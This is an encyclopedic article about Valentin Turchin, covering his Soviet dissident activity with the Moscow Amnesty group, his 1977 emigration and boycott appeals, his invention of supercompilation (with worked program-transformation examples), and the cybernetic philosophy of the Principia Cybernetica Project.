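MacBride was right that such a group could not work normally in the Soviet Union. The KGB arrested Kovalyov at the end of December 1974. On 18 April 1975 officials of the Moscow prosecutor's office arrested Tverdokhlebov and searched the homes of Turchin, Albrekht and the Ukrainian writer Mykola Rudenko, a group member in Kiev. The search of Turchin's home lasted more than twelve hours. According to *18 April 1975* in the Chronicle of Current Events, the searchers took about 200 items, including the first volume of Alexander Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, Turchin's handwritten notes and the Amnesty group's papers. They left anything Amnesty had printed abroad or written on its letterhead, perhaps to avoid a direct quarrel with London.

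Two days later Turchin and seven other members asked the head of state to return the papers so that the group could "function normally". On 21 April he, Orlov and the dissident Tatyana Khodorovich appealed to the Western public's self-interest as well as its sympathy. They described the arrests as steps towards a secret confrontation with the West, in which the Soviet state was first securing itself at home, and warned that other nations might also suffer from the suppression of independent groups.

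The procurator's office repeatedly said that Tverdokhlebov's arrest had nothing to do with Amnesty. Turchin rejected this in a statement to the press on 26 October 1975, which the Chronicle of Current Events summarises in *Before the Trials of Kovalyov and Tverdokhlebov* (1975). He listed the searches of 18 April, the arrest of Kovalyov and his own interrogations. He had also learned that the authorities had opened a case on him. He argued that neither prisoner had broken even the restrictive Soviet laws, and that investigators read these laws so broadly that "each word of truth that the authorities don't like is labelled slander".

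The official papers largely support his account. According to the list in the Bukovsky Archive's *January–December 1975*, six days before the arrest the KGB sent the party leadership a report on Tverdokhlebov's "criminal activities" as a member of two organisations, one of them the Moscow branch of Amnesty. Nathans quotes an April 1975 memorandum, possibly the same document. In it, the head of the KGB and the chief procurator accused the applicants of seeking immunity for anti-Soviet activity through Amnesty. In Kiev, Rudenko's interrogators told him he was accused of belonging to the group but left this out of the written record. They also pressed him to resign.

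The indictment gives the procurators a partial defence. Most of the charges concern letters and collections about Soviet prisoners and psychiatric hospitals, which Amnesty's rule kept outside the group's work. But one charge concerns a 1973 letter in which Tverdokhlebov asked the president of South Vietnam to release political prisoners there, which is the kind of appeal an Amnesty group makes.

Sakharov worked out from the investigators' questions to Turchin that Tverdokhlebov was charged with distributing Sakharov's article "The World Half a Century from Now". He telegraphed the court in April 1976 to say that he alone was responsible for the article, but the judge refused to accept the telegram as evidence.

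### The Moscow Helsinki Group

On 1 August 1975 the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and nearly every European state signed the Helsinki Final Act. The Soviet government gained recognition of Europe's post-war borders and in return promised to respect human rights. Orlov saw that Soviet citizens could hold it to this promise, and on 12 May 1976 he announced a group, later known as the Moscow Helsinki Group, that would collect complaints of violations and send them to the signatory governments.

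Some biographies say that Turchin was instrumental in founding the Moscow Helsinki Group. The Chronicle of Current Events' *Moscow Helsinki Group* (1976), which prints the declaration, does not list him as a member. Ludmilla Alexeyeva, who signed the declaration, names eleven signatories in *The Human Rights Movement During Detente*, but not Turchin. The U.S. Helsinki Commission's *Thematic Survey* of the group's documents also lists ten people who joined later, and he is not among them either. He may have felt that the chairman of an Amnesty group should stay out of an organisation devoted to Soviet cases, though Orlov belonged to both.

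Turchin defended the group within days of its foundation. On 15 May the KGB detained Orlov in the street and gave him an official warning, and the state news agency TASS told foreign readers that he was a provocateur who had "once" worked in science. Turchin and Sakharov replied that Orlov had published three pieces of research in 1974–75, and that he was out of work only because institutions refused to employ him for political reasons. Turchin was in the same position. He and Sakharov also supported the group's call for similar groups in other countries.

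Alexeyeva's account suggests two less direct contributions. She writes that Orlov turned to foreign governments and the foreign public because direct appeals to the Soviet leaders had failed, and she names Turchin among those who wrote such appeals. After the Final Act, the American congresswoman Millicent Fenwick met Orlov, Turchin and the scientist Veniamin Levich in Moscow. Fenwick later proposed the law that created the U.S. Helsinki Commission, drawing directly on what Moscow activists had told her. There is thus better evidence that Turchin influenced the American commission than that he helped to found the Moscow group.

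### The departure of October 1977

The arrests of Helsinki Group members began in February 1977. Alexander Ginzburg, who distributed Solzhenitsyn's fund for the families of political prisoners, was among the first, and the KGB held him in Kaluga, south-west of Moscow. That summer Turchin set out to accompany Ginzburg's wife there, but plainclothes men seized him on his way to meet her and drove him to Kaluga. He refused to answer questions about Ginzburg, and they let him go home. He had learned from them that Ginzburg faced a charge of anti-Soviet agitation, which carried up to ten years for a second offender.

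On 3 October Turchin wrote to the leaders of the Italian Communist Party. His letter appears in the Chronicle of Current Events' *Letters and Statements, August–November 1977*. He supported a request for help for Orlov, Ginzburg and the Jewish activist Anatoly Shcharansky, and added the names of six other people awaiting trial. After three years without a post, he still believed in socialism, and he hoped that the Western communists' new interest in human rights would lead to a true socialist democracy.

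Investigators summoned him the next day. They asked who had given Ginzburg the idea of working as Sakharov's secretary, and when Turchin looked baffled, they explained a theory that Solzhenitsyn had planted Ginzburg there to extend his influence. Turchin again refused to answer. They then sent him to the visa office, which gave him an exit visa valid until 15 October. *Those Who Have Left, November 1977*, in the Chronicle of Current Events, records that he flew out on 14 October. In Vienna, he and another dissident on the journey, the astronomer Kronid Lyubarsky, found that a tape recorder, cameras and a typewriter had disappeared from their luggage. The Soviet airline's representative told them to complain wherever they liked.

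Nathans writes that Turchin accepted the KGB's offer of emigration after years of unemployment and threats of arrest, which is probably the most accurate description of his departure. "Emigrated" alone makes it sound like a free choice, but "expelled" is too strong, since Turchin received a visa and used it. The Soviet government did expel other people outright. In December 1976 it took the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky from prison and sent him abroad in exchange for a Chilean communist leader.

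The treatment of other dissidents that autumn shows what a refusal might have meant. A police officer told Lyubarsky to find a job by the next day or face a charge of parasitism. On the day Turchin left, a KGB official told Khodorovich to leave the country at once or face prosecution. The Chronicle records no such ultimatum to Turchin, and it is unclear whether he had applied for a visa before October. But like Lyubarsky he had no job, and investigators already had a file on him.

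According to some accounts, the Soviet authorities let him go because of pressure from the US Congress and foreign scientists. The Chronicle's detailed report of his departure does not mention such pressure. He had a contact in Congress through Fenwick, and foreign scientists had campaigned for members of his group, but neither fact shows that foreign pressure won him the visa.

The timing suggests a more general explanation. A conference in Belgrade to review the Helsinki accords opened on 4 October, the day Turchin received his visa. Lyubarsky, his wife and the former political prisoner Boris Vail left on the same day as Turchin, and Khodorovich and the defence lawyer Dina Kaminskaya followed in November. The KGB seems to have been getting rid of troublesome people in a way that would attract less attention abroad than further trials. If so, foreign opinion mattered, but it need not have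 been opinion about Turchin in particular.

The novelist Georgy Vladimov, who had just returned his membership card to the official writers' union, succeeded Turchin as head of the Amnesty group. In his report for 1982, the head of the KGB told the Soviet leader that the group no longer existed.

### The call for a boycott

In May 1978 a Moscow court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five of internal exile. That month *Nature* published Turchin's article "Why you should boycott the Russians". He returned to the subject that September in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, after courts had also convicted Ginzburg and Shcharansky.

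Turchin had already used the reasoning behind a boycott in the appeal of April 1975, when he told the Western public that Soviet repression threatened the West's own future. A boycott would also carry out a warning made a few months after that appeal. Staff at Leiden University in the Netherlands had written to the Soviet Academy of Sciences on behalf of Kovalyov and Tverdokhlebov, warning that the arrests might seriously affect scientific contacts.

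The boycott could succeed only if the Soviet leaders wanted Western science enough to give something up for it. The 1970 letter to the Soviet leaders supports this assumption, since it described how far the newer industries lagged. Alexeyeva also believed that Western opinion restrained the Soviet leaders. She credits it with the early release of Brodsky and of the writer Andrei Sinyavsky, and thought that persecution would otherwise have been wider and harsher. But these releases followed protests made while contacts continued, so they are weak evidence for cutting contacts off. The Leiden warning did not help Kovalyov, who received seven years in a camp.

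One can object to a boycott, much as MacBride did to the Moscow Amnesty group, that people who want a government to release prisoners have to keep talking to it. A boycott also hurts the scientists it is supposed to help, because Soviet dissidents relied on foreign visitors to carry their views abroad. Turchin had reached Fenwick only because she came to Moscow. A boycott also conflicts somewhat with the 1970 letter's case for freer information, unless it is short and the government gives way.

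Turchin returned to the subject in two letters of January 1980. *Physics Today* printed "Boycott Helsinki meeting" under his name and that of Philip Handler, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who had probably written a reply. *Science* printed "From Helsinki to Hamburg". Both letters most likely concerned the Scientific Forum, a conference the Helsinki signatories were about to hold in Hamburg. On 22 January the Soviet authorities banished Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky. In response, Handler's academy suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy for six months in February, a measure well short of a general boycott.

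In July 1985 *Physics Today* published Turchin's letter "Orlov in exile". Orlov had by then finished his seven years in the camp and was serving the second part of his sentence in Siberia. He left for the United States the following year and later taught at Cornell University.

By then Gorbachev was in power and had begun to speak of openness and democratization. In December 1987, just before his summit with Reagan in Washington, Andrew Rosenthal of the *New York Times* asked Soviet émigrés what they thought of him. Turchin called Gorbachev's words significant and unprecedented but only a beginning, and he had the impression that in recent months "things have started curving down". His caution was reasonable, since Soviet transmitters were still jamming Radio Liberty and the first national elections with competing candidates were more than a year away.

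## Computer science and cybernetic philosophy in New York from 1977

Turchin arrived in the United States in 1977 and joined the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences at New York University. In 1979 he moved to the City College of New York, where he was professor of computer science until he retired on 1 September 1999. In 1998 he co-founded a software start-up, SuperCompilers, and in 2005 his curriculum vitae at Principia Cybernetica still listed him as its chief scientist. He died on 7 April 2010 in Oakland, New Jersey, after a long illness.

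The company took its name from a project that Turchin had begun in Moscow in the early 1970s. A supercompiler is a program that reads another program and writes a faster one that does the same job. He described the idea in a Courant report in 1980 and again in *The Concept of a Supercompiler* (1986), the journal article that other researchers usually cite.

Turchin's small group at City College consisted of Robert Nirenberg, James Piccarello and his son Dimitri, and the US National Science Foundation paid for part of the work. Joslyn, another student, became his collaborator in philosophy. Turchin's influence is easier to trace among his old colleagues in Russia. The 1977 Refal manual named none of its seven authors, perhaps because one of them, Turchin, was a dismissed dissident. He listed them all in the 1986 article. Another of the seven, Sergei Romanenko, was still publishing on supercompilation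 in 2012.

### How a supercompiler works

Most program-improving systems of the time applied rewriting rules to the text of a program. Some had hundreds of rules, and it was hard to know which to apply and in what order. Turchin preferred to treat the program as a machine and observe it running. His supercompiler, whose name he made from "supervise" and "compile", runs a program with its input left unknown, records everything that could happen, and writes a new program from the record. He called the idea "a product of cybernetic thinking".

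A function that joins two lists is a good example. Here `[]` is the empty list, and `x:xs` is a list with first element x and remainder xs.

```
append([], ys)   = ys
append(x:xs, ys) = x : append(xs, ys)
```

The function `append` copies its first list one element at a time and attaches the second list at the end. To join three lists, a programmer can write `append(append(xs, ys), zs)`. If xs has three elements and ys has two, the inner call copies the three elements of xs, and the outer call copies all five elements of the result, for a total of eight copies. The second copy of xs is unnecessary.

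The supercompiler starts from this expression, with all three lists unknown. Turchin called such a partly unknown state of a computation a configuration. Running it forward is called driving. The outer call cannot proceed until it has the beginning of its first list, so the inner call has to move first, and there are two cases:

```
append(append(xs, ys), zs)
   if xs is []:      append(ys, zs)
   if xs is x:xs':   append(x : append(xs', ys), zs)
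                     x : append(append(xs', ys), zs)
```

In the last line, the part after `x :` is the starting expression again, with xs' in place of xs. Driving it further would only repeat the same steps, so the supercompiler links it back to the start. This is folding, and it turns an endless tree of possible computations into a finite graph. The other branch, `append(ys, zs)`, also returns to itself after one step. The supercompiler then turns the graph into a new program, the residual program:

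```
join3([], ys, zs)   = join2(ys, zs)
join3(x:xs, ys, zs) = x : join3(xs, ys, zs)
join2([], zs)       = zs
join2(y:ys, zs)     = y : join2(ys, zs)
```

This program copies each element of xs and ys once, so it makes five copies instead of eight.

Turchin's own example works in the same way. One function replaces every A in a string with B, and another then replaces every B with C. For a string of n symbols, the two functions together take 2n steps. His supercompiler merged them into a single function that turns both A and B into C in n steps. A language that evaluates expressions only when their values are needed would also take n steps, but it would have to work out which call to evaluate next on every run, whereas the supercompiler does this once, in advance.

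Folding fails if the configurations keep growing. Turchin showed this by rewriting the first function so that it collects its output in a separate store. The store starts empty and gains one symbol at each step, so no configuration ever repeats. The supercompiler then has to generalise. It compares two similar configurations, replaces the part that differs with a variable, discards what it built from the earlier one and starts again from the general version. Here the variable stands for any contents of the store, and the graph closes.

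However, the supercompiler can then no longer use the information it had gathered about the contents. The new program still goes through the symbols twice, and Turchin admitted that it was not significantly more efficient than the original.

A supercompiler therefore needs a test for when to generalise. Nepeivoda (2016), in *Turchin's Relation for Call-by-Name Computations*, explains the one Turchin devised, which uses only the stack of unfinished function calls. If the stack was once g, f and is now g, h, f, and the call to f has not changed in between, then a call has been added in the middle while the top looks the same, which suggests a loop. No test can recognise every loop correctly, so most supercompilers risk generalising too early in order to be sure of stopping. Turchin gave a partly informal proof that his test always stops the process. Formal proofs came later, including Nepeivoda's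 for languages that evaluate arguments only when needed.

### Why Turchin called it a metasystem transition

Turchin had used the term "metasystem transition" for the emergence of a new level of control in evolution. In 1993 he defined a metasystem, in the context of programming, as a system that "examines, controls, and manipulates" another. The supercompiler fits this definition well because it manipulates another program's computations, deciding how far to run them, which ones to merge and which to generalise. It fits his structural definition less well, because that definition involves many copies of a system joining under a new controller, and the supercompiler has no equivalent of these copies. But the idea is more precise in computing than in biology, because one can say exactly what controls what.

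Supercompilation also had a practical use in compiling programs. An interpreter is a program that takes another program P and some data and carries out P's instructions one by one, which is slow. If a supercompiler processes the interpreter with P fixed and the data unknown, the residual program is in effect a compiled version of P, which does the same thing without the interpreter's overhead.

The supercompiler can then process itself with the interpreter fixed and P unknown, which produces a compiler for the interpreter's language. One more step of the same kind gives a program that produces compilers. The Japanese computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura had discovered in 1971 that interpreters could be turned into compilers in this way. Turchin made the same discovery independently several years later and acknowledged Futamura's priority.

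For this to work, the supercompiler has to be written in the language it processes, and programs must be able to serve as data. Turchin therefore needed a code that turns variables and function calls into plain symbols. The variable s1, for example, becomes `*S1`, and a real asterisk becomes `*V` to avoid confusion. He proved that no such code can leave all ordinary data unchanged. If one did, the coded form of s1, which is ordinary data, would be its own code. Then s1 and its coded form would have the same code, and nobody could tell which of the two it stood for.

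### How much faster?

Turchin tested the method on interpreters. He defined a simplified version of Fortran in about 70 lines of Refal and used this Fortran to write a short program that calculated factorials. The supercompiler examined 44 configurations and kept ten. The resulting program ran about 40 times faster than the interpreted original. A small Lisp program sped up by about as much.

Joslyn later wrote that supercompilation makes programs dozens to hundreds of times more efficient. Turchin's two results support "dozens", but only for programs that had been running through an interpreter, where there is a lot of waste to remove. None of his measurements in the 1986 article comes near a hundred. Ordinary programs gain much less. Merging the two string functions saved half the steps, and joining the three lists takes five copies instead of eight. *The Next 700 Program Transformers*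 (Hamilton 2021) cites a proof by Morten Heine Sørensen that a standard form of supercompilation can speed up a program only by a constant factor, however long the input, though the constant may be large.

The supercompiler itself was slow. It took almost two minutes to process the factorial program on an IBM/370 mainframe, and it was too big to process itself as a whole. Turchin hoped that a better implementation of Refal would make it 10 to 20 times faster and that self-application would speed it up by another factor of 40.

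Neil Jones and his colleagues in Copenhagen achieved self-application first, with MIX, a much simpler program that handled one function call at a time and did not generalise. A programmer had to mark by hand which calls MIX should remove. Turchin, who finished his article during a semester in Copenhagen, conceded that his own group had "probably overemphasized the automatism of supercompilation". He compared the problem to building an aeroplane, where a stronger engine also weighs more. Ten years later he published the paper "A Self-Applicable Supercompiler".

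### Supercompilation after Turchin

Researchers in Copenhagen produced a simplified version of supercompilation in the 1990s to explain the method. They called it positive supercompilation, because it keeps track of what an unknown value is but not of what it isn't. Its best-known test is text search. A simple program that looks for "aab" and finds "aa" followed by the wrong letter starts again from the second letter, which it has already read. Supercompilation produces a program that uses the letters already read and never goes back. This is essentially the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which computer scientists had worked out by hand.

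Positive supercompilation can't improve a naive program for reversing a list. That program reverses everything after the first element and then appends the first element at the end, copying the whole reversed part each time. For 100 elements it makes 4,950 copies, while a better program needs only 100 steps. Hamilton developed distillation for such cases. A supercompiler looks for repetition by comparing expressions, but distillation compares the whole graphs that supercompilation produces from them, so it can find repetition that comparing expressions would miss. *Distilling Programs to Prove Termination* (2020) uses distillation to turn a program into a simpler form that stops exactly when the original does. It is easier to prove that the simpler program stops.

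Turchin had expected such uses. He proposed to show that a program's output always has some property by supercompiling the program together with a test for that property. If the residual program always returns "true", the property holds. In a small demonstration, he used the statement that a string consists only of asterisks if adding an asterisk to the front gives the same string as adding one to the end. The supercompiler turned the comparison of the two strings into a program that checks whether every symbol is an asterisk.

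Turchin and Andrei Nemytykh, a computer scientist in Pereslavl-Zalessky, later built a more advanced Refal supercompiler, SCP4. Researchers used it to verify cache coherence protocols, the rules that keep processors' copies of shared data consistent. *Verifying Programs via Intermediate Interpretation* (2017) repeats this for protocols such as MESI and MOESI but adds an intermediate interpreter, which the supercompiler must remove in the same run that proves the protocol safe. Lisitsa and Nemytykh also report that researchers have used supercompilation to look for attacks on insecure cryptographic protocols. A failed attempt is inconclusive, however, because the supercompiler may have generalised too early and lost facts it needed.

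Despite these uses, few programmers have adopted supercompilation. The documentation of Mazeppa, a recent supercompiler, attributes this to the method's unpredictability. OCaml's *Mazeppa* page gives the example of a program that checks whether a logical formula can be true. The supercompiler tries to work through the formula in advance for every combination of values, so both the time this takes and the size of the new program grow exponentially. Mazeppa lets programmers mark functions that it should process separately, and its documentation advises against supercompiling a whole program at once. The project started in July 2024 and was still changing in December 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

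Others have tried to control the growth by producing several residual programs and choosing among them, as in *Controlling the Size of Supercompiled Programs using Multi-result Supercompilation* (2020). In *Supercompilation 40 years later*, Klimov (2012) had already listed this choice and making the process stop among the field's main problems.

*Compiling by Proving* (Zhao, Hildenbrandt and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that avoids the growth by working on small, fixed pieces. It runs a formal description of a machine on unknown values, links states that repeat, and compiles the resulting graph into faster rules. Applying it one instruction at a time to the virtual machine that runs programs on the Ethereum blockchain gave an average speed-up of 2.19 times over 2,756 tests. Compiling the whole of a small Rust program with a loop of 1,000 rounds cut its running time from 2,438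 seconds to under five, a speed-up of 522 times. Methods of this kind can therefore give speed-ups in the hundreds, but this one came from a single program with a very slow starting point.

### Set theory and the Principia Cybernetica Project

In 1987 Turchin published "A constructive interpretation of the full set theory" in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Constructive mathematicians accept an object only if there is a procedure for building it, while ordinary set theory also accepts infinite sets that no procedure could finish building. Turchin tried to give all of ordinary set theory a constructive meaning. He treated a formal statement as a machine that generates predictions, and a prediction as the claim that some process will stop. For example, to say that a number with a certain property exists is to predict that a search through the numbers will end. He then added a user who interacts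 with these machines, and explained numbers and sets in terms of that interaction. He wrote up the full theory only as a technical report.

He soon applied the same idea to knowledge in general. In 1990 he and Joslyn founded the Principia Cybernetica Project to develop a cybernetic philosophy collaboratively, using computers to link concepts, arguments and objections. Francis Heylighen of the Free University of Brussels soon joined as the third editor. The project's website, one of the earliest on the Web, opened in 1993. According to Joslyn, it was the first in Belgium.

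Turchin and Joslyn set out the founding ideas of the Principia Cybernetica project in *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which they wrote in October 1989. They defined knowledge as a model that generates predictions and so helps a system decide what to do. They described God as "the highest level of control in the Universe". This pantheism evidently came from Turchin, because Joslyn at first objected to it and only later came to value it. They also predicted that people would merge into larger beings. That idea was Turchin's too, since he had written about a "Super-Being" in *The Phenomenon of Science* before he worked with Joslyn.

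### Super-beings and cybernetic immortality

The Manifesto predicts that humanity will integrate in two ways. Cultures will grow together into a world society with a world government, and some individuals will join physically into "human super-beings" by connecting their nervous systems. Turchin and Joslyn saw this as a route to immortality. They regarded a person as a way of organising matter, which might survive even if all the matter were replaced. Death had been useful, they argued, while evolution worked through genetic variation, because old bodies had to make room for new ones. But evolution now proceeds through culture, and each death destroys a brain that could produce new ideas. They also called it "a shame to die before realizing one hundredth of what you have conceived".

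They hoped this "cybernetic immortality" would give people an ultimate goal as belief in an immortal soul declined. They admitted that their ideas about integration were still abstract and vague, and that for now people could realistically hope only to live on through their work.

Integration had to be voluntary, so Turchin and Joslyn expected only a small part of humanity to choose it. The rest would live on as "human plankton", unable to compete with the super-beings, who would control the universe. The passage is uncomfortable to read because Turchin had spent years defending people against a powerful state, and the choice is hardly free if those who refuse lose all influence over the future. In 1993 Heylighen, Joslyn and Turchin published a milder version. They called the cosmos an "arena for evolution" instead of a battlefield and removed the sentence about being unable to compete, but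 kept the plankton comparison and the prediction about control.

The super-beings differ from the global brain, the idea that people and computers linked by networks will form one collective intelligence. Joslyn credits Turchin with expecting computer networks to produce this global mind as the next metasystem transition, and the project led to a study group on the subject. But in 1989 Turchin and Joslyn thought all of humanity was unlikely to unite in a single being, because evolution tends to add new forms of life on top of a growing base of simpler ones.

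The Manifesto ends with the conflict between integration and freedom, which Turchin and Joslyn called real but not insoluble. They argued that cells kept their biological functions, such as metabolism and division, when they joined to form bodies, and that the body's life depends on those functions. In humans, they wrote, the corresponding function is the "creative act of free will", which a super-being must preserve as an "inviolable foundation".

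The biology suggests the opposite, however. As Turchin had noted in *The Phenomenon of Science*, parts that join a larger system lose abilities they needed on their own, and cells in a body divide only when and where that serves the whole. If free will in a super-being is like cell division in a body, one should expect the super-being to restrict it severely.

Turchin and Joslyn's partial reply was Turchin's old argument that evolution stalls without new ideas. This is a good reason for a super-being to keep some of its members creative, but it doesn't protect people outside the super-being or members whose ideas are of no use to it.
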